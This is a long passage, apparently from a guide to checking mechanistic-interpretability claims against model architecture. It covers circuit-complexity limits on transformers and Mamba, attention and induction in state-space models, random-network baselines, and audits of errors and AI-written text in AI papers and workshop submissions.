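It is less certain whether fewer layers could follow the links. Sanford and colleagues show that the depth has to grow with log *k* if the model is not too wide, but they assume the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which was unproved when they wrote. It concerns how many rounds of communication a group of computers with limited memory needs to distinguish one large cycle from two half-sized ones. Even if the conjecture is true, the result describes growth for large *k*, so it doesn't establish that four layers are too few for eight links in a text of 100 tokens. The evidence for that comes from the training runs.

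Recurrent models such as Mamba, which process the text one token at a time, can't use the doubling trick in so small a model. The same paper proves that they need either a depth of at least *k* or a width at least proportional to *N*/*k*⁶, where *N* is the length of the text. This is a real difference between the two designs when *N* is large and *k* is moderate. But with *k* = 8, *k*⁶ is 262,144, so for a text of 10,000 tokens the required width is a constant times 0.04. The theorem therefore gives no practical reason to doubt a paper that reports eight links in a five-layer Mamba model.

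### Limits from circuit complexity

Another group of theorems covers transformers of any fixed depth. They come from circuit complexity, the study of what networks of simple logic gates can compute as the input gets longer. They use two classes of problems:

- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input. A gate may take any number of inputs, and some gates compute a majority vote.
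- **NC¹** contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Complexity theorists generally believe that NC¹ contains more.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text length. An attention head adds up many numbers, and circuits with majority gates can do such sums in constant depth, so a fixed stack of layers becomes a circuit of constant depth. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such transformer can correctly evaluate logical formulas like "(true and false) or true" at every length.

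State-space models such as Mamba carry a fixed-size state from token to token, but *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) argues that this does not make them better than transformers at tracking something that changes. Suppose five cups stand in a row and the text lists swaps between them. Finding the final arrangement for a list of any length is among the hardest problems in NC¹. The paper proves that Mamba, like the transformer, can solve only problems in TC⁰, because a constant-depth circuit can combine all of its state updates in parallel. A classical recurrent network, which applies a nonlinear function at every token, escapes this limit and can track the cups with one layer.

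### The assumption behind these limits

The conclusions about formulas and cups depend on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, which no one has proved. In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* still described superpolynomial lower bounds against general TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem. Researchers lacked strong bounds even for depth-three threshold circuits.

AI systems solved many problems in the same field that autumn. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems on 6 October. One of them shows that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a statement about circuits that add and multiply numbers (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). Neither result determines whether TC⁰ equals NC¹.

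A third result shows why limits that depend on a conjecture call for caution. The exponential-time hypothesis holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, takes time at least 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* > 0, where *n* is the number of variables. Complexity theorists had derived many hardness results from it. In October 2026 OpenAI proved it false, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Similarly, if TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem would still be correct, but it would no longer rule out evaluating formulas or tracking cups. A reader should check the status of the assumption that the two classes differ before using the theorem to reject a paper.

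### What these theorems can refute

If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a paper would be wrong to claim that a circuit in Llama 3 8B correctly tracks the five cups through any number of swaps when the model answers without generating intermediate text. A claim that the model tracks them through 20 swaps would not conflict with the theorem.

Even a list of 1,024 swaps would not produce a contradiction. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs leaves 512 steps, then 256, and just one after ten rounds. If each round takes about one layer, the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B are more than enough, though the model may not learn this method in training. The limit applies only when the list keeps growing and the number of layers stays fixed.

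Impossibility results also depend on numerical precision. If a theorem allows unlimited precision, a single number can encode the entire text, and the impossibility results no longer apply. Two theorems about "transformers" can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong. Real models use numbers of 16 bits or so, so theorems that assume unlimited precision don't show that real models have unlimited abilities. Most impossibility theorems also require a correct answer on every input, whereas interpretability papers usually report how often a model is right on a test set.

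The limits above apply to a single forward pass, in which the model computes one next token. A model that writes out intermediate steps reads them back in and can continue the computation through all its layers again. For example, if it writes down the arrangement of the cups after every swap, it only has to apply one swap at a time. For the linked-token task, Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can follow *k* links if it writes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to *k*.

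A few written steps may not be enough to take a computation outside TC⁰. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that if each step is in TC⁰ and the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the whole computation is also in TC⁰. With a two-symbol alphabet, for example, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens, and a circuit can check them all in parallel. The proof doesn't establish how much longer a chain has to be before it adds power.

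A paper on a mechanism for multi-step reasoning should report whether the model answered immediately or wrote out intermediate steps first. Without that detail, a reader can't tell which limit applies.

### How trained models use their depth

A model with enough layers for a computation may not use them for it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the current prediction but had little effect on the computations for later tokens. They concluded that the second half mostly refines next-token probabilities and doesn't produce intermediate results for further use.

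Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder questions use more layers. One of their datasets contains questions that chain several facts together, such as a question about the birthplace of a book's author. The doubling trick is little help here, because it works when the links are in the text and every position can resolve its own link in advance. A model that has to recall the author before it can look up the birthplace would presumably need more layers for each additional fact. They calculated the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect on later positions. This average did not rise with the number of facts, or with the difficulty of problems in a mathematics dataset. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirmed that Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for reasoning, underuse their depth.

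This evidence consists of averages, so a mechanism that involves a few heads could be present without moving them. The samples were also small, with 20 examples for each number of facts or level of difficulty. When Csordás and colleagues mapped which layers build directly on which others, they found isolated pairs of layers like those induction heads would produce. They also trained smaller transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, and these did use later layers for later steps in the four examples examined. The standard design therefore allows this use of depth, even if large pretrained models make little use of it.

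Suppose a paper reports that Llama 3.1 70B recalls one fact in layer 20, uses it to recall a second in layer 45, and uses that to recall a third in layer 70. The architecture permits this, and no theorem rules it out. The finding would still be surprising given the measurements by Csordás and colleagues. The paper would need patching results showing that each later recall depends on the one before it.

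## When the architecture check gives the wrong verdict

An architecture check can go wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, the reader rejects a claim that is possible, usually because the reader and the paper use the same word in different senses. In a false pass, the reader accepts a claim that the architecture allows but that is untrue of the trained model. Some false alarms come from miscounting layers. Others, which are harder to spot, come from applying transformer vocabulary to a model of another design.

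### Attention weights in a model without attention heads

It would be a mistake to reject a paper for reporting how strongly the last token "attends" to an earlier one in a pure Mamba model. Such a model has no attention heads, but *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) showed that the state-space step of a Mamba layer can be rewritten as a matrix of token-to-token weights.

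Take a single channel, meaning one coordinate of the vectors that pass through the layer. At position *t* the layer updates a state *h* and computes an output *y*:

- *h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ
- *y*ₜ = *C*ₜ*h*ₜ

*A*ₜ sets how much of the old state survives, *B*ₜ how the new input enters it, and *C*ₜ how the layer reads it out. The layer computes all three from the input at position *t*. If the state starts at zero, the second output is

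*y*₂ = *C*₂*A*₂*B*₁*x*₁ + *C*₂*B*₂*x*₂

and in general *y*ᵢ is the sum of α(*i*,*j*)*x*ⱼ over all positions *j* up to *i*, where

α(*i*,*j*) = *C*ᵢ · (*A*ᵢ*A*ᵢ₋₁ … *A*ⱼ₊₁) · *B*ⱼ

This has the same form as attention, since each output is a weighted sum over the current and earlier positions. Suppose the state is a single number, with *B* and *C* always 1, *A*₂ = 0.9 and *A*₃ = 0.5. In the third output, the first token then has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, the second 0.5 and the third 1.

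These weights add up to 1.95 because Mamba doesn't apply the softmax that makes a transformer's attention weights sum to one. They can also be negative. The weight between two tokens depends on every token in between, through the product of the *A*s. Mamba also has far more matrices than a transformer. Ali and colleagues compare two small image models, one with 384 Mamba channels per layer and one with 3 attention heads per layer. Each channel's matrix is a sum of several, one for each coordinate of the state. "Head 5 of layer 10" therefore has no fixed meaning in the original Mamba, although Mamba-2 groups channels into heads.

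Researchers can also intervene on these weights. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set α(*i*,*j*) to zero for chosen pairs of positions, in nine consecutive layers at a time. They used 672 facts that all their models completed correctly, such as who owns Beats Music. Blocking the path from the subject ("Beats Music") to the last token in the later middle layers made the right answer less likely in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, as it does in GPT-2. But GPT-2 relied on the words for the relation ("is owned by") mainly in its early layers, while the Mamba models relied on them only in later layers. Only GPT-2 depended on the first token of the text.

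One experiment has no counterpart in a standard transformer. The state fades slowly in some channels and within a few tokens in others. Between the subject and the last token, blocking only the slowest-fading third of the channels had much the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest-fading third had almost no effect.

Sharma and colleagues, who had earlier studied factual recall in Mamba, doubted that anyone could cleanly block the information flow between a single pair of tokens, partly because each Mamba layer also contains a short convolution. Before the state-space step, this convolution mixes every token with a few tokens before it. Endy and colleagues reply that the simple method reproduces the pattern known from transformers. That is good evidence that the method works in practice, but not that the block is complete. The convolution usually spans four tokens,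 so information about the end of the subject also reaches the next three positions and can travel on from there.

When Endy and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the last token to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They don't explain why. The intervention may be doing something other than removing information, so this result also calls for caution.

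The architecture check works again once the paper's definition of attention is clear. The product formula covers only positions *j* up to *i*, so a claim that a token in an ordinary Mamba language model attends to a later token is still false.

### Induction in an unexpected component

A transformer needs two attention layers to perform induction, which is continuing a repeated pattern. Anyone looking for the same behaviour in Mamba would probably start with the state-space part, because it carries information over long distances.

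In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to recall the value paired with a key. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the model should answer "3", the value paired with the key "C". The actual sequences had 32 key-value pairs, from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens.

To find out where a model links "C" with "3", they replaced the earlier "C" with another token, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then took the vector at one position in the original run, at the input to the second layer, and copied it into the altered run. If copying the vector at "3" restores the answer, the first layer had stored "C" there, as in ordinary induction. If copying the vector at the final "C" restores it, the first layer had already moved the answer to that position. The table gives the average probability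 of the right answer for the widest models.

| Model | Intact | "C" replaced | Restored at "3" | Restored at the final "C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

By this measure the transformer used induction and Mamba did not. Mamba seemed to retrieve the answer directly, in one layer.

Arora and colleagues then retrained Mamba with shorter convolutions. A window of two tokens, the shortest that includes the previous token, was enough for the task. With a window of one token or no convolution, the model scored near zero. Next they restored the output of the convolution alone. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to a useful degree, the first layer's convolution brought the key and its value together at the following key ("F" in the example), so the state-space part only had to retrieve the pair.

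Arora and colleagues count this as induction because it has the same two stages, association and then retrieval, though they call the storage position unusual. Only one of the ten models would qualify under a stricter definition that requires storing the key at its value. "Mamba does induction" is true of these models by the paper's definition, but "Mamba's state-space part does induction" is wrong about the association stage. A reader who knows only how transformers do induction could reject the first claim because everything happens in one layer, and accept the second because the state-space part looks like the natural place for induction.

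The location also changes with the task. In a second task, grammar rather than adjacency links the key and the value, as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by". The widest Mamba model without convolutions still gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%. Restoring the vector at the value now recovered the right answer, so this model had learned a two-layer induction much like a transformer's.

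Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, dispute that transformers and state-space models differ in mechanism. They found the same two-step retrieval in large pretrained models of both kinds. They attribute the disagreement to Arora and colleagues' use of models with at most three layers on synthetic tasks. Arora and colleagues suggest that the two-layer induction Mamba learned without convolutions may explain such findings, and they list their reliance on synthetic tasks as a limitation. A claim about where induction happens in a 7-billion-parameter Mamba model therefore needs an experiment on that model.

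### Retrieval in hybrid models

Bick and colleagues call the two-step mechanism gather-and-aggregate. In a multiple-choice question, a gather head condenses each answer option into the vector at the option's last token. An aggregate head then reads those vectors and picks out the correct option.

A version of Llama-3.1-8B cut to its first 18 layers, with only one attention head left in each of the last two, still scored 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Removing either of those two heads lowered the score to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The reduced model's average on six tests of knowledge and common sense stayed at 39%, because those tests don't require it to pick a letter. The MMLU drop may overstate how much the full model depends on these heads, since the reduced model had no other heads in those layers to take over.

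Bick and colleagues found the same mechanism in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no standard attention. They use "head" for any component that moves information between positions, so the gather head they report is real even though the model's configuration file lists no attention heads.

Hybrid models let researchers test which type of layer does the retrieving. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) hid a sentence in irrelevant text of up to 4,096 tokens and asked three hybrids (RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6) to find it. Every model scored 0% when all attention heads were set to zero during generation. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt, which can help state-space models, did not restore retrieval.

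Jamba still had near-perfect retrieval with only 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer, chosen because they focused on the fewest tokens. Its MMLU score then fell by six points, compared with about 42 when all attention was off. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tests, it lost 9.1 points with the five heads and 6.6 with no attention, so the selected heads seem to have done some harm there. According to the paper's abstract, the reduced model preserves 84% of MMLU performance. If that means 84% of the original score, it conflicts with the other figures, because a six-point loss would imply an original score of about 38, which could not have fallen by 42 points.

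Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention and that the state-space layers contribute nothing to it. Their ablation supports the first claim better than the second. It shows that retrieval fails without attention, but retrieval could need attention and still use the state-space layers. Michalak and Abreu also point out that setting heads to zero distorts the input to every later layer. Bick and colleagues found a narrower role for attention in pretrained hybrids, where the attention layers take over the aggregate step and the state-space layers could still do the gathering.

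In a later paper, *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) used the concentration of retrieval in a few heads to build a hybrid. They ablated the heads of a transformer with about a billion parameters on a synthetic retrieval task, kept the ten most important as attention heads, and trained recurrent heads to replace the rest. The ten heads were 2% of the total, and the hybrid recovered over 95% of the original's performance on retrieval-heavy tests. To check a claim about such a model against its architecture, the reader needs to know which individual heads use attention, not just which layers contain it.

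### Asking what the paper means by a word

Before calling a component impossible, a reader should find out how the paper defines it. Each of these claims sounds wrong if the reader assumes a standard transformer:

| Claim | Objection | Definition that makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| The last token in Mamba attends to the subject | Mamba has no attention heads | "Attention" is the weight α(*i*,*j*) in the rewritten layer |
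| The first layer of Mamba performs induction | An induction head needs an earlier attention layer | "Induction" is association followed by retrieval, in any components |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B has a gather head | The model has no attention heads | A "head" is any component that moves information between positions |

The paper has to give its own definition of attention, and its measurements have to follow that definition. If a paper reports attention weights from a pure Mamba model that sum to one at every position, it has to explain how they were normalised, because rewriting a Mamba layer as attention doesn't produce such weights. If a paper mentions "attention head 5 of layer 10" in the original Mamba and gives no formula, the reader can neither rule out the claim nor check it.

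### Features found in random networks

False passes are harder to notice because nothing in the claim looks wrong. A transformer with random weights has the same configuration file as a trained one, so every claim that passes the check for the trained model also passes for the random model, which has learned nothing. Researchers can test a method by applying it to both models. If the findings are similar, they are not evidence of learned computation.

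Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, with the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix;
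- a model randomised in the same way except for its token embeddings;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control that feeds the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector.

For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, explain what activates each one. Llama then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activate the feature. The score, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment.

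In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Standard measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations were also broadly similar for the trained and randomised models. But in the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower.

A random network can yield explainable features because it preserves structure that is already in the text. Suppose each input vector *x* is a combination *Dz* of many possible features, only a few of which are active in *z*. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives *WDz*, which is still a combination of the same few features. An autoencoder can recover them and a language model can explain them, even though training did not produce them. Heap and colleagues found some support in toy models for this explanation and for the idea that random networks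 make their inputs sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

Two earlier results seem to conflict with the findings of Heap and colleagues. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores separate trained one-layer transformers from random ones, which Heap and colleagues say fits their own results for small models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recover much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess because a rare word is often a distinct concept, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a fork, need not be rare.

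One measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, did distinguish the models. Heap and colleagues found that in trained models this spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low, and many features responded to just one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average explanation score doesn't establish learned computation, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. A paper that offers only such a score has not yet supported a mechanism claim.

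### Dead salmon and null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this concern to most interpretability methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some brain regions seemed to respond because the standard analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

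The paper reproduces the effect in a BERT model with entirely random weights. Using 300 film reviews, it tests whether components of each layer's activations correlate with whether a review is positive. Several correlations are statistically significant, and a probe predicts sentiment better than chance. The correlations are easy to deal with, because a standard correction for multiple tests removes them. With 200 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, about ten would be significant by chance. It is harder to deal with a result that is well above chance but no better than the same method achieves on a random network.

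*The Dead Salmons* separates four causes of such failures. The estimate may be noisy. The type of explanation may fit the network badly. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found by enumeration for the small "exclusive or" network. Or the researchers may have measured one thing and claimed another, for instance by treating a successful probe as evidence of a mechanism. The paper treats having several equally good explanations as the deepest problem, because more data of the same kind won't resolve it.

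Its practical remedy is a null model, a version of the network that keeps the architecture but lacks the claimed mechanism. If the trained network gives a stronger result than all of *B* random versions, the *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 are enough for a value below 0.05. Alternatives that need less compute include shuffling the labels or randomising only one block of layers.

*The Dead Salmons* argues that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are themselves statistical remedies. This is its reply to researchers who would expect better methods, not statistics, to solve these problems. The paper doesn't deny that a network implements one particular algorithm, as some researchers hold, but argues that the evidence still has to single that algorithm out. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather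 than test them.

A null model can also show how much of a measured effect is real. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026) measured how closely each attention head's output aligns with the value vector at its own position. In Pythia-6.9B the average alignment was 0.340. With a value vector from a random earlier position instead, it was still 0.198, so 58% of the apparent effect did not depend on the token's own value. Across nine models with 5,408 heads, this share ranged from 48% to 63%. The effect was therefore real in each model, but only about half as large as the raw figure.

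Basavaraj and Kumar also checked that their code read the model's heads in the right order. No configuration file can reveal a mistake in this order, and the code can run without an error because the array keeps the same shape. In Pythia-160M, reversing the order would turn head 3 into head 8, and both exist. To test the order, they rebuilt the head outputs from the attention weights and value vectors and compared them with the model's own. The relative error was 0.0002 with the correct layout and between 1.39 and 1.50 with deliberately wrong ones.

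### Heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

Beating a random network shows that training produced something, but not that a component has the role a paper gives it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, put attention heads through four tests:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability:** a probe can read information about the task from the head's output.
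- **Repair:** after an ablation, restoring the head's own output in the same prompt undoes the damage.
- **Transfer:** copying the head's output into a different prompt makes the model perform the operation from the original prompt.

Papers often rely on the first three. Quirke studied heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on short tasks such as arithmetic, comparing numbers, and adding or subtracting clock times.

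One head in Qwen carried general information about the prompt and not the instruction to add, although it had looked like a strong candidate for selecting the operation in the clock tasks. Removing the set of five heads it belonged to damaged those tasks by 1.875 nats and other tasks by at most 0.486. Restoring the head's output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from its ablation. Quirke then copied its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Copying from a prompt that asked for the *same* operation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the first increase was not evidence that the head had transferred "add".

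The head is head 0 of layer 0, which every transformer with attention heads has, so it can never fail the architecture check. Quirke's main table lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the repair test over the prompt, and all eight failed transfer. In each case, the copied output had almost no effect, moved the answer the wrong way or did no more than the controls.

A failed transfer could also mean that the test is too weak to detect a real role. Quirke checked this with cases where a transferable state was known to exist. In Qwen, a known task vector raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small model trained for the purpose, the intervention overrode the instruction in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random control. However, only one of three training runs developed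 a state strong enough to test. Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that the large models lack a transferable "add" state, since it may lie in other components or be spread over several heads. The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Still, the results show that passing all of the first three tests doesn't establish the fourth property.

### A method that worked on dense models and not on a mixture of experts

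Evidence that a method works on one architecture may not carry over to another. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested a way to find circuits that needs little compute. For each text, the method records how sharply each attention head focuses on a single token, then groups heads whose focus tends to be sharp on the same texts. To test whether a group matters, Xu ablated it and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets, each with the same number of heads as the group.

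The method worked on two dense models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, which use all their weights for every token. On OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, its grouping of attention heads at first found no structure in ordinary text. Xu then sorted the texts by which experts the model had used. In one of the four resulting sets, the groups of heads matched known head types better than in any of ten random splits of the texts, so by the usual statistical standard the method had found structure.

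The ablations on ordinary text gave these results, where a positive number means that the model's predictions got worse:

| Model | Heads removed | Change in loss (nats) | Average for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 10 | +1.435 | −0.121 |
| Pythia 1B | 9 | +0.050 | −0.236 |
| OLMoE, texts where the group was found | 22 | −0.647 | −0.075 |
| OLMoE, all other texts | 22 | −1.245 | −0.198 |

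Removing the group from OLMoE improved its predictions, most of all on texts where the group was supposed not to matter. Removing a circuit that the model relies on should have the opposite effect. The change for Pythia is small, but its accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so that group does seem to matter.

The OLMoE result is less clear-cut than Xu presents it. On the texts where the method found the group, ablation also lowered the raw score of the correct token by 1.52. Xu counts this as a change in the wrong direction, but a lower score is damage under the paper's criteria, and the paper recommends this measure over loss. The measures therefore give conflicting results on those texts, while on the other texts all three improved. The group was also larger and more scattered than those in the dense models, with 22 heads across eight layers. Since OLMoE is the only mixture-of-experts model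 in the study, the experts may not be the reason the method failed.

All 22 heads exist in OLMoE, and nothing in its design prevents them from forming a circuit. A claim that they do, based on the statistical test alone, would have passed the architecture check, and only the ablation gave a reason to doubt it.

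## How often papers fail: audits of published papers and observations of submissions

Nobody appears to have measured how often interpretability papers make mechanism claims that the model's architecture rules out. Researchers have measured related rates, including mistakes of every kind in published AI papers, AI-written text in workshop submissions, and references to works that don't exist. None of these can substitute for the missing rate. Checking whether a paper's references exist, for example, doesn't establish whether the model has the attention heads that the paper names.

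### Mistakes in published AI papers

The broadest of these measurements comes from *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which checked 2,500 papers sampled at random from the major AI conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. It used a system built on the language model GPT-5. The model first lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between a table and the text. It then re-examines each item and drops those that look like false alarms. Its instructions exclude matters of judgment such as novelty and writing quality.

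The system flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Most of the mistakes were minor. A mistake was potentially substantive if it could change a result or mislead a typical reader, and the share of papers with at least one of these ranged from 23.8% at ICLR to 36.0% at TMLR.

Bianchi and colleagues checked all 316 flags in a subset of 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They drew the 60 from papers with at least one potentially substantive flag, so the figure may differ for the rest. They also planted 90 errors in copies of five papers they had co-written, and the system detected 60% of them. If both figures held for the whole sample, the average paper would contain 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes.

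The number of these mistakes that contradict a model's architecture is unknown. The system sorts mistakes by where they appear: 54.0% were in mathematics and formulas, 31.4% in the text, 9.3% in tables and figures, and 5.3% in cross-references. A sentence about head 14 of GPT-2 small would count as a mistake in the text, along with wrong definitions and misstated dataset sizes. The sample also covers AI research as a whole, including work on robotics and recommendation systems that makes no claims about mechanisms.

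One of the published examples resembles an architecture check. A paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs, and the system flagged the figure and gave about 0.3 million instead. It had no search tool, so the correction must have come from GPT-5's training data. The system could catch a reference to head 14 in GPT-2 small the same way, because that model's dimensions appear in many documents. For a model released after GPT-5's training, it would need someone to supply the configuration file. The 60% detection rate may therefore be too high or too low for architectural errors.

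The system also raised false alarms. One paper precisely defined *Z* as a vector of probabilities, but the system flagged it, probably because other papers use *z* for something else. A reader who rejects "attention" in a Mamba paper without looking for the definition makes the same mistake. Other false alarms came from converting PDFs to text. One conversion dropped a square root sign, which made a correct convergence rate wrong. A similar fault could turn "layer 3" with a footnote mark "2" into "layer 32".

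Flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't explain all of the increase, since the count also rose when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages. They did not test whether AI writing contributed.

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues compared papers with their code in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. They took 100 random empirical papers from NeurIPS 2025 and could retrieve code for 87. An AI agent found 609 discrepancies in these, with a median of seven per paper. Eleven researchers judged 120 findings and called 1.7% of them incorrect. The two main problems were missing code and code that did something different from what the paper describes. An audit like this could catch a mismatch such as a paper naming GPT-2 small while its code loads GPT-2 medium, but the total doesn't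 show how many discrepancies were of this kind.

### Submissions to an interpretability workshop

The nearest figures from within the field come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, held alongside the large AI conferences. It received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and one person was first author on six. The program chairs, who are specialists, reported that they often read an abstract three times without understanding its claims.

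The chairs ran every submission and review through Pangram, a commercial text detector, to estimate how much of the writing came from language models. Pangram divides a text into chunks and gives each a probability of containing AI-generated text. The chairs counted a chunk as AI-generated if its probability was above 0.75, and scored each paper by the percentage of its chunks above that threshold.

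Before the review period, they also ran two automated screens, one for abstracts that Pangram rated as heavily AI-generated and one for invented references. A chair then read every flagged paper. They rejected 59 of the 801 submissions (7.4%) at this stage, all for an incomprehensible abstract or egregious invented citations. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many submissions were AI-written or made false claims. A paper with a readable abstract and real references would have passed this stage even if it reported an attention head that doesn't exist.

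More than 90% of the spotlight papers, the workshop's top tier, had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged as AI-written. Scores rose as the tiers got lower, and were highest for rejected and desk-rejected papers. The method partly explains the desk rejections, because a high score for the abstract was one way a paper could be considered for desk rejection. Reviewers of the other papers may have objected to the writing, the research or both. The pattern is decent evidence that experts rated heavily AI-written papers lower, but much weaker evidence about whether the mechanism claims in those papers were false, since nobody tested the claims.

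In 2024, almost all reviews appeared human-written. By 2026, half contained at least one chunk flagged as AI-generated, and 17% consisted entirely of flagged text. Heavily AI-generated papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 from reviews classified as AI-generated and 3.08 from those classified as human-written.

These averages could differ because the two kinds of review covered different papers. The chairs therefore looked at the 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had at least one review of each kind. For the same paper, the AI-generated reviews' recommendation scores were 1.38 points higher on average than the human reviews' scores, and all four component ratings were higher too. These 24 papers alone can't show whether AI reviewers favour AI writing or rate every paper generously. They also don't show which reviewers were right, although the human specialists were presumably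 better placed to notice an incoherent claim.

### What a text detector can and cannot establish

The workshop borrowed its scoring method from NeurIPS, where the results led to a dispute. In 2026, the conference's position paper track required authors to write the text themselves and use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. Pangram flagged every part of 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%), according to NeurIPS (2026).

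The result depended heavily on the length of the pieces. Pangram may flag a piece even if a person wrote some of it, so longer pieces make a mixed paper look more uniformly AI-written. The share of submissions scoring at least 90% was 42.7% with Pangram's default pieces of 250 to 350 words, but only 12.7% with pieces of about 100 words. Pangram also missed more AI writing when the pieces were shorter. The organisers had ChatGPT write ten position papers, and all ten scored at least 90% with the default pieces, but only seven did with the shorter ones.

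The organisers chose the shorter pieces, rejected 178 submissions and asked for evidence of human writing in another 123. They gave two main reasons to expect that Pangram would rarely flag human work. First, Pangram scored all 159 papers from a 2022 conference, written before ChatGPT was released, below 50%. Second, the organisers had a language model edit passages from ten of those papers in various ways, and Pangram flagged none of the passages after edits that the policy allowed, such as proofreading.

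Critics replied that an error rate measured on one set of papers may not hold for another. According to BestHub's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated*, one critic ran Pangram on recent papers by the track's own chairs and got scores of 69%, 45%, 36% and 24%. The critic offered these as a reason to distrust such scores in general, not as proof that AI had written the papers.

The objection has some merit. Papers from 2022 can't show how the detector scores writing by people who have since picked up phrases from chatbots, and ten passages is a very small sample. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 26% of such passages, it would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the ten. The chairs' scores don't resolve this either, because outsiders don't know how much AI contributed to those papers. Under the track's rules, a score of 69% would have led to rejection only if the authors had denied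 using AI or failed to declare it.

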